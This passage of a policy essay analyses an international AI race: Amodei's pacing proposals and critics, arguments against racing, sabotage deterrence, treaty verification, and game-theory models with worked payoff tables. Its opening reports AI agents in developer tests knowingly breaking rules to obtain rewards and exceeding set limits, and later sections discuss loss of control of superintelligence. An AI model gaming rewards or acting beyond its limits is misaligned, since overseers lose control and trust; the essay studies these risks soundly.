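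Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain rewards, citing reports by OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute on the year's incidents. Making such systems more capable may only help them get around the next rule.

These incidents arose in tests run by developers, so they can't show how often a government's systems would exceed their limits in ordinary use. But companies with more expertise than almost any ministry still failed to keep their own agents within the limits they had set. The consequences could be worse in a government. If a military agent attacked a rival's computers without orders during a stand-off, the rival would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

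The Pentagon could still be right that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment, because the incidents don't show how harmful delay would be. But anyone making that judgement must now account for the harm imperfect alignment has already caused, and has reason to expect that harm to grow as agents become more capable.

### Spending a lead on safety

Amodei called for slower progress partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because AI had become much more useful for building its own successors. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

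He doesn't want to halt training. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have much the same access to an AI company as its employees and would check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to admitting them whether or not its competitors did. Next, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

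Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not allow China to overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to protect American models from theft. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes him as accepting that democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as the American lead allows.

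This limit is a problem for his plan because he hopes for an extra year or two, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies only six or seven months behind. If China kept up its pace while the United States gave up a year of progress, China would end up about half a year ahead. To get the time he wants, the United States would have to slow China as well, by agreement or otherwise.

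ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would itself slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies save effort by following American ones. They can train their models on the answers of stronger American models (distillation) and copy techniques that others have already shown to work. If this saves them six months, and American companies kept each new model private for six months longer, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from each model.

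Keeping a finished model private gives testers more time before the public can use it, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, since the company might meanwhile be using the model to build the next one. Restricting how much computing power companies may use, or how much research they may hand to AI, would provide the kind of time Amodei wants. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under such restrictions, but probably not all of it.

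Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He argues that as AI does more of the work, having more computing power increasingly means having more researchers and workers. He considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not. If five American companies shared the country's computing power equally, each would have only about 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. He also considers what would happen if export controls failed or the United States lost its lead by accident.

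Carl Shulman thinks a pause late in development is worth more than a pause now, for much the same reasons as Amodei. Researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and by then they can have capable AI to help them. A country that uses up its lead too soon may have none left when the lead would do the most good. In his essay, Amodei in effect applies this reasoning and concludes that the late stage has begun.

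Waiting for the best moment to pause is risky because governments might not recognise it. If AI research suddenly speeds up, the period in which a pause would be most valuable could last only a few months, and a government might spend those months arguing about whether the period had begun. Officials would also have to stop a project just as its rewards seemed closest. A country that planned to pause late would do well to choose its warning signs beforehand and give someone the power to act on them.

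In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead proposes a legally required waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day period.

Lifland uses his group's model to estimate, with wide uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. If these estimates are anywhere near right, even the longer wait would provide only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei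 says would make a great difference.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day promise almost laughably small. He imagines six more generations of Claude before a critical point. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, even if the company could do no other useful work in the meantime. Amodei calls the promise a first small step and an experiment, so it is fairer to judge it as practice for a longer wait than as a solution.

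Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a company's good safety practices because employees and customers demand them. He concedes that this works better if the company is in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do so, while its safety practices remain far from adequate.

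In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts rather than demonstrates that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He argues that a slightly better model wouldn't obviously give a country military domination, because factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that none of those things mattered.

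His objection matters because the limit determines how much safety the plan can achieve. If falling slightly behind for a year would do little lasting harm, the United States could slow down for longer than its lead. But if that would be disastrous, slowing down for even half the lead might be reckless, since no one can measure the lead to within a month or two.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research but proceed as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei accept a similar limit on how much the United States can slow down if talks fail, but Lifland would try talks before treating that limit as fixed.

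### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence from the premises used to justify it. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. But they argue that a state would have to overcome three barriers to benefit from winning: war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

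The first danger is war, because a rival that believed the same things would see the project as a threat to its survival. A decisive advantage would have to come suddenly and overcome nuclear deterrence, so the rival would want to act before the project finished, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might expect to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

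Better security would keep the rival from stealing the research and easily erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict, although players in a game risk much less than national leaders do.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that a race would increase the chance of a war over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

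A state that avoids war must still control the superintelligence it has built. A superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every army and every other AI only by improving very quickly, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. That speed would also leave researchers little time to devise new controls, and the old ones might not work on a much more capable system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should consider loss of control both more likely and more damaging than someone who doesn't.

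Finally, a controlled superintelligence would give enormous power to the company, project leader or security agency that ran it. They could use its military advantage against people at home as well as foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A country that won a race to protect democracy from China could therefore lose its own democracy. Racing would increase this risk because the project would have to proceed quickly and in secret, without public debate.

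A state with an 80% chance of getting past each of the three barriers would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all of them. Racing might still look better than letting a rival win. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If the government regards both outcomes as equally terrible, it would race, but it should hold back if it could reduce the 20% to below 10%. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on what each side can learn about the other.

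Katzke and Futerman's argument is weak against someone who expects AI to provide an ordinary advantage, such as better logistics or faster intelligence analysis. They accept this, and say that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. In practice, the two aims may be hard to separate, because the same companies, chips and general-purpose models would serve both.

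Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in their 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* that espionage could make any lead short-lived, so the prize might be smaller than racers expect. They also argued that racing takes time and resources from alignment research and encourages secrecy. In a later paper with Matthew Rendall on the triple risk of a race, they add what they call the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of many independent developers may decide the outcome for everybody. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

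That last point helps explain why a race is dangerous, but also why two governments that agreed to hold back might worry about a third. The usual reply is that very few countries could now afford the computing power for a superintelligence, so an agreement between the United States and China would address most of the danger for some years.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter a race without trusting each other. If each state expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain AI dominance, none would have much reason to try. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, except that the threat is to disable a project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman count the danger of attack as a reason not to race, and under this proposal the same danger could restrain states.

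For mutual sabotage to work as a deterrent, a state must notice the rival's project in time, be able to damage it, and convince the rival that it would dare to. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage. Bombing data centres might, but the targets would be in the United States or China, and either country could respond with nuclear weapons. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who say in the title of their reply that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has set out changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

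It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A warhead in flight is easy to recognise, but an attempt at dominance may look like another large data centre until it is nearly complete. A state could act too late if it waits for proof, or start the war it wanted to prevent if it attacks on suspicion. A defender of the proposal could say that repeatedly delaying a project by a few months, at low risk, might be enough to make racing unattractive. That seems plausible for covert sabotage, but after several such attacks the victim would probably hide its next project better or retaliate.

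### What an agreement would have to measure

An agreement would let states restrain each other with less danger of war, but each would have to be able to check that the others were complying. Katzke and Futerman think the evidence of compliance wouldn't have to be perfect, because they see the race to superintelligence as a trust game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

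If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Even weak inspections might give a state that much confidence that the other side will hold back.

The confidence a state needs in its rival rises quickly as the payoff for racing alone grows. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 11, no amount of confidence would be enough, because the game would have become a prisoner's dilemma. The claim that rough verification would be enough therefore depends on the belief that a lone racer would gain little, which people who hope to win the race and control a superintelligence dispute.

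Inspectors could start with computing power, since it is the easiest to see. With current methods, a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can photograph, and a lot of electricity and specialised chips. But counting chips wouldn't show what they were being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for millions of customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records from the operators or devices built into the chips, with outside auditors and whistleblowers as a further check.

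They would also have to look at how companies do their research. A country could obey a limit on the size of its data centres while AI agents inside them quickly found better methods. Amodei's waiting period would require inspectors to know when a company had finished training a model and whether it had used that model to improve the next one. Satellite images wouldn't show this. Embedded evaluators might be able to tell, but both China and the United States would have to accept comparable scrutiny of their companies.

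Each side would worry that inspectors might discover too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because it is hard for a state to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger its security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later added that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

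Katzke and Futerman recommend controlling only projects to build superintelligence. They expect these projects to differ from general-purpose AI in two ways: the projects will stand out from most civilian AI, and nothing else will depend on them until they succeed. States could protect some of their secrets by keeping the largest training centres away from the computers that run military AI. This separation may be harder to maintain now that companies use the ordinary models they sell to develop more advanced ones.

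This distinction will also become less clear as methods improve. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. If the number of chips required halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years. The treaty would have to lower its ceiling each year, and inspectors would have to search smaller and more ordinary sites. Violations at those sites would be harder to recognise, and governments would have more unrelated secrets to protect there.

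## Game-theory models of a race between states

Katzke and Futerman's argument that rough inspections would be enough depends on their example, in which a state that raced alone gained little. Other researchers have tried to derive such payoffs from more basic assumptions about how likely a hurried project is to go wrong, how much speed a state gains by neglecting safety, and how bad it would be to lose. They reach different conclusions about whether two sensible governments would race, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

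### A worked example

In a simple game with invented numbers, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets 0. Each state either races or pauses, and pausing means going only as fast as safety allows. A state that races alone wins for certain. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. Each racer also adds an independent 15% risk of a catastrophe, in which nobody gets the prize and both states lose C. If C is 2, each state loses twice the value of the prize.

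If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing too. If it races instead, it has an 85% chance of the prize, worth 1, and a 15% chance of the catastrophe, a loss of C, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is better if this is more than 0.5, which means C must be below 0.35 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.33.

If the rival races, a state that pauses can't win and still faces the rival's 15% risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −0.15C. If it races too, the chance that neither project fails is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, and the chance of a catastrophe rises to 27.75%. Its expected payoff is then half of 0.7225, or 0.36125, minus 0.2775C. Racing is therefore better if C is below about 2.83.

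| Size of C | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.33 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.33 to 2.83 | Pause | Race | Trust game |
| Above 2.83 | Pause | Pause | Neither state wants to race |

Two governments with the same technology and the same rivalry could therefore be in any of the three situations, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. The trust game occurs only within a narrow range of those views, because a second racer nearly doubles the danger, which soon becomes a reason to stay out of the race as the perceived harm increases.

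Now suppose the total risk stays at 15% when both states race, perhaps because only the first system to be finished is dangerous. Against a rival that races, a state that also races has an expected payoff of half of 0.85, or 0.425, minus 0.15C. If it pauses, its expected payoff is −0.15C. Pausing doesn't make the state any safer, because the rival's racing creates the full 15% risk anyway. Racing is therefore better by 0.425 however large C is, even if C stands for human extinction.

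The first threshold stays at 2.33, so above it the two states are in a trust game, and this never becomes a game in which both simply pause. Fear of catastrophe can lead a state to hold back alone only if its own project would add to the danger.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

Real governments can do more than race or pause, since they can also skip one test or ten. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of that choice. (Shulman is the researcher whom 80,000 Hours later interviewed.)

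"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

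Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That can be enough for a weak team to beat a strong one if μ is small, but it helps little if μ is large, because ability then mostly decides the race.

Building a safe AI is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

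Enmity in this sense depends on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be, as well as how much it minds losing to its rival. In the worked example, losing is worse than winning by 1 and a catastrophe is worse than winning by 1 + C, so enmity is 1 ÷ (1 + C). The thresholds of 2.33 and 2.83 for C correspond to enmities of 0.30 and about 0.26. A government that hates its rival can still have low enmity if it fears losing control of AI enough.

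Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium at each of three levels of knowledge. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. When a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance rises by the reduction divided by μ, and each extra win is worth the safety level times *e*. But the team would already have won 1 time in *n*, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and loss balance when safety equals μ ÷ (*en*), capped at 1.

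If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, its safety is *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

If every team has full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. For example, if the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team and enmity is 1, a safety level of 0.5 would let the second team overtake it with a level just under 0.3. The second team would then have almost a 30% chance of success, whereas losing would bring it nothing. To remove that incentive, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.2.

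Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. A team that doesn't know its own capability might be the strongest, so it doesn't want to spoil a race that it could win safely. Once it learns that it is weak, it loses little by being reckless. If capabilities are public, a strong team must also cut corners whenever a rival is close behind. In the last row, however, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because with low enmity and a small μ, it helps more that teams can see when they are far apart.

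Adding teams usually increases the danger (third row). It can reduce the danger when capabilities are private and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues advise reducing enmity, encouraging teams to merge and favouring research where risk-taking brings little reward.

These results depend heavily on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is only one thousandth. A team near the front therefore gains a great deal from each precaution it drops.

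### What luck does to a race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that rule. In its model, two states compete to deploy a dangerous military technology, and the weaker one sometimes wins by luck. A parameter called decisiveness, or *m*, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 73% of the time if *m* is 10, but only about 55% of the time if *m* is 2.

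Risk generally rises with decisiveness, the degree to which a small advantage determines who wins. A state has little reason to skip a safety test if doing so would barely improve its chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that hype about rapid, certain progress could be dangerous because governments that believe it will expect a small advantage to decide the race. A government that doubts the hype might still cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival believes it.

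Luck also changes the finding about knowledge of capabilities. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, letting each side see the other's capabilities makes the race safer. When the rivals are close and everyone knows it, both quickly become more careful as luck matters more, because cutting corners no longer wins the race. When capabilities are secret, weak states keep taking risks, and luck makes it more likely that one of them wins.

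Whether the United States and China should reveal how advanced their AI is depends on where the race stands, which neither can measure well. Disclosure helps early, when nobody knows which methods will work, and may hurt near the end if the last steps are clear and the two countries are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on average, a state is never better off for learning its own capability, but governments can hardly choose not to learn it.

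Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's experiments are dangerous too. Each state is then less responsible for the outcome, so it takes less care. If one state minds disasters less than its rival, the more careful rival also lowers its safety in response. They apply this to autocracies and democracies, on the grounds that democracies tend to avoid casualties in war. The model assumes this difference and does not measure how careful any particular government is with AI.

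### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that making a dangerous technology safer can increase the danger if it persuades governments to use something they would otherwise have left alone.

Their model is about deployment, so it is the closest to a government's choice about relying on AI. Two states gradually learn about a technology, each with three levels of knowledge to reach. At any time, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk, so both states have a reason to wait.

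In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the other catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the leading state uses the weaker version while the other waits, and both use the powerful version if the other catches up. Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

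Suppose researchers cut the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16%. Each use becomes safer, but two states that had been holding back now use it all the time, and the overall chance of a disaster goes up. Cutting the risk further, from 16% to 10%, would reduce the overall chance, since the states already use the powerful version all the time and can't use it more.

This complicates the case for hurrying alignment research. If governments will rely on AI whether or not it is ready, Stafford and colleagues' model supports the research, most clearly when enmity is high, because bitter rivals deploy powerful systems even when those systems are quite dangerous. If governments are holding back out of fear, a small safety improvement could do harm. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting to share safety results until the results reduce risk substantially, or working on a less powerful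 version so that states will choose it instead.

Safety research can make governments more reckless only if they know roughly how risky a system is and respond to changes in that risk. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, so real states could do worse than the paper's charts suggest.

Their other main result concerns states that are behind, which they compare to runners near the end of a race. A runner slightly behind may see that cutting a corner is the only way to win, while runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating and those far behind give up. When enmity is high and the laggard's basic technology works fairly well, the risk of disaster can fall if the laggard catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

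An American lead over China could thus make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how desperate China was and how good its systems already were. One way to deal with a frustrated laggard is to offer it a deal, and *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the size of the gap determines whether both sides would keep to the deal.

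### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, argues that a state would sometimes keep to a ban on superintelligence out of self-interest. Supporters of a ban often hear that no state would do so. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four variables:

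- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead, and combines such things as computing power and research progress.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at lower values it shares in the benefits.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states, and can be larger than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, sets how far chance can overturn a lead.

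In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe, or races, with a 15% risk if it wins. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, and acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Racing gives a state a boost equal to a lead of 0.15. Unlike in the worked example, a state that pauses can still beat one that races, and if it does, nobody suffers a catastrophe. Even a state that pauses alone therefore has some influence over the risk.

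The four worlds are the possible combinations of stable outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. Trust is a trust game, so it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table shows where each world begins and ends according to the model's formulas when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

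| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If C is 2, two equal states could agree to pause, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. If one state leads by 0.1, they can't make such an agreement, because the laggard gains more by racing. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner is confident enough to pause, but the laggard still races. If C is 4, an agreement is possible when the states are equal or the lead is 0.1, and both states would pause without one when the lead is 0.2.

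A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If the two are level and W falls from 1 to 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier, and at a σ of 0.2 the threshold is again about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. But their formulas always produce a winner, so the model doesn't cover a race that nobody finishes, and σ measures how much luck matters, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness does.

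Roussel and colleagues say that two of their worlds, Trust and Subversion, are new because their model lets a catastrophe be worse than losing and gives states only two choices. The first change is smaller than it seems, because any enmity below 1 in the earlier models already makes a disaster worse than a rival's victory. C and W together are equivalent to an enmity of W ÷ (1 + C).

The restriction to two choices matters more. When states can lower their safety by degrees and know each other's capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues find only one stable outcome for any pair of rivals, and trust can change the result only if there are two. A state may find it worthwhile to cheat a little even when breaking the whole agreement isn't, and its rival will then do the same. The stability of a moratorium would therefore depend partly on whether inspectors could catch small violations.

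The model also uses "pause" in an unusual sense, because when both states pause, one of them still safely builds a superintelligence and wins the prize. A real moratorium might mean that nobody wins it. If a joint pause were worth nothing in the worked example, a state would want to race against a pausing rival until C reached about 5.67 instead of 2.33. The lower figure is more appropriate if states mainly want to avoid falling behind, since neither would fall behind under a ban.

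Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly regard loss of control as damaging, and that a stable moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether a government's C is 1 or 10. In his memorandum, Hegseth prefers imperfect alignment to delay, which suggests that the US Department of War would choose a low value.

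### Who still sees a prisoner's dilemma?

Some people still describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma even though many researchers fear that C is large. One reason is that the state that takes a risk may not suffer all of the resulting harm.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, with a coefficient for the strength of the rivalry. In the paper's wider theory, AI keeps getting cheaper to use, but people can only check its work as fast as they can think, so the amount of work that AI can do and nobody can afford to check grows. Whoever deploys unchecked AI keeps the gains and passes part of the risk to others, so it is rational for each to deploy it even though the hidden errors accumulate for everyone.

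In the worked example, each state suffers C in full. If a racing government counted only a quarter of C as its own loss, it would be tempted to race against a pausing rival until C reached about 9.33. A catastrophe can then be very bad for the world without being bad enough to deter the government that risks it. This seems a reasonable description of an unreliable system that damages foreign banks or hospitals, but it fits human extinction poorly, since no government could shift that loss onto others.

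Another reason is that racing may benefit states before anyone builds AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, includes these earlier benefits in its model. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model combines the prisoner's dilemma with the trust game and accounts for states' beliefs about the costs of AGI and when it will arrive.

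Interim returns could matter, as the worked example shows. Suppose racing earns each state an extra 0.1 from better software and industry along the way, whatever happens later. The upper limit of the prisoner's dilemma then rises from 2.33 to 3, and a state would race against a racing rival as long as C was below about 3.62. Much of what companies earn from AI today is a return of this kind, so a pause would be easier to accept if it let them go on selling existing models.

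The conclusion can change again if the danger builds up over time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, starts with competitive games and then adds cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Adding them has much the same effect as raising C.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the label "prisoner's dilemma". It notes that the common argument that someone else will build AGI if we don't has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked example, that structure exists only when C is below 2.33, even in the version where racing is always the best reply to a racer.

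### A race that nobody should want to win

All of these models predict what states would do if they understood their own interests. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, warns against inferring people's interests from what they do. For example, chess champions may play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers (draughts), but their effort doesn't make it a chess tournament or win them anything.

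*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the AI race to several cities each hauling a huge wooden horse through their own gates, determined to get it in before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that sees a neighbour pulling hard can infer that the neighbour expects treasure, but not what is inside.

Her point matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on agreements. Both justifications depend on racing being in each side's interest. If it isn't, a government might achieve more by persuading its rival that AI is dangerous than by trying to develop it faster.

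Grace leaves open what the horses contain, so her argument doesn't show that the payoffs favour restraint. The comparison also makes restraint look safer than it may be. The soldiers in the Trojan horse sack the city that lets them in, but an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm every country, including those that refused to build one. A country that expected this would have good reason to stop its rival from building one, but its own restraint would protect it only from a second.

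She does show that the case for racing depends heavily on an estimate of C, which its supporters seldom give. In the worked example, a government that says it has no choice but to race is claiming either that C is below 2.33 or that its rival will certainly race and its own project adds too little danger to matter. The second claim depends on the government's beliefs about its rival, which it cannot get from any model.

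### If the choice is how far to delegate

These games are about building AI, except for Stafford and colleagues' model and, in part, Emery-Xu and colleagues'. A government deciding how much to let AI run its diplomacy or armed forces faces different payoffs.

There may be no single prize for relying on AI. As in the example of the 20 contests, each use of AI may bring a state only a small advantage, and the state can take a task back from AI if things go badly. In the models' terms, the winner's advantage is low and luck matters a lot, and both favour caution. The exception is a crisis that could decide a war, where one faster decision might be worth as much as the prize in a development race.

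Delegation to AI also comes in degrees, so models in which states lower their safety gradually fit it better than models with only two choices. A government can choose any level of reliance between banning AI advice and always obeying it. It can cut the time for review from an hour to 50 minutes, and its rival can then cut to 45. Such small cuts would easily erode a pledge to keep people in charge, and foreign inspectors would find it much harder to check how carefully an official reads a recommendation than to find a data centre.

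The biggest difference may be in how the risks combine. In a development race, the total risk might not rise when a second state joins, whereas two automated systems that respond to each other could be far more dangerous than either alone. Stafford and colleagues mention the fear of "flash wars", similar to the sudden stock market falls that trading algorithms have caused.

Suppose that in the worked example the risk of catastrophe is 15% if one state delegates and 40% if both do. Once C was above 1.2, a state would hold back if its rival delegated. It would still delegate if its rival held back, until C reached 2.33. Between those figures, each state wants to be the only one to delegate, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Each might try to commit first, for example by announcing that its systems will respond automatically, hoping the other will then keep people in charge. If both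 commit at once, both delegate and the risk is 40%.

Some harms from delegating to AI fall on only one side. An AI that concedes too much in a trade negotiation hurts the state that trusted it and helps its rival. A government has more reason to be careful about such mistakes, but Stafford and colleagues find that their two main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

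Their warning about safety research also applies to AI advisers. Better alignment can increase the danger to a country if its government responds by trusting the adviser with more decisions. If an adviser causes a crisis in 1% of its decisions and the government trusts it with 10 decisions, the expected number of crises is 0.1. If better alignment cuts the rate to 0.5% and the government then trusts it with 40 decisions, the expected number doubles to 0.2.

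Leaders have made a similar trade-off when delegating to people. Stafford and colleagues recall that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they couldn't reach him. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a nuclear war. Because he kept the decision secret, it could help his forces fight but could not deter an invasion, and Soviet leaders could not respond to the risk it created.

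## What earlier arms races and automated warning systems show

Governments have often had to guess whether a rival was racing, and in several cases historians can now check the guess against what the rival was doing. The Cold War is also the closest precedent for relying on machines out of fear, because both superpowers used computers to judge whether a nuclear attack was coming or had begun.

### Three rivals, as feared and as found

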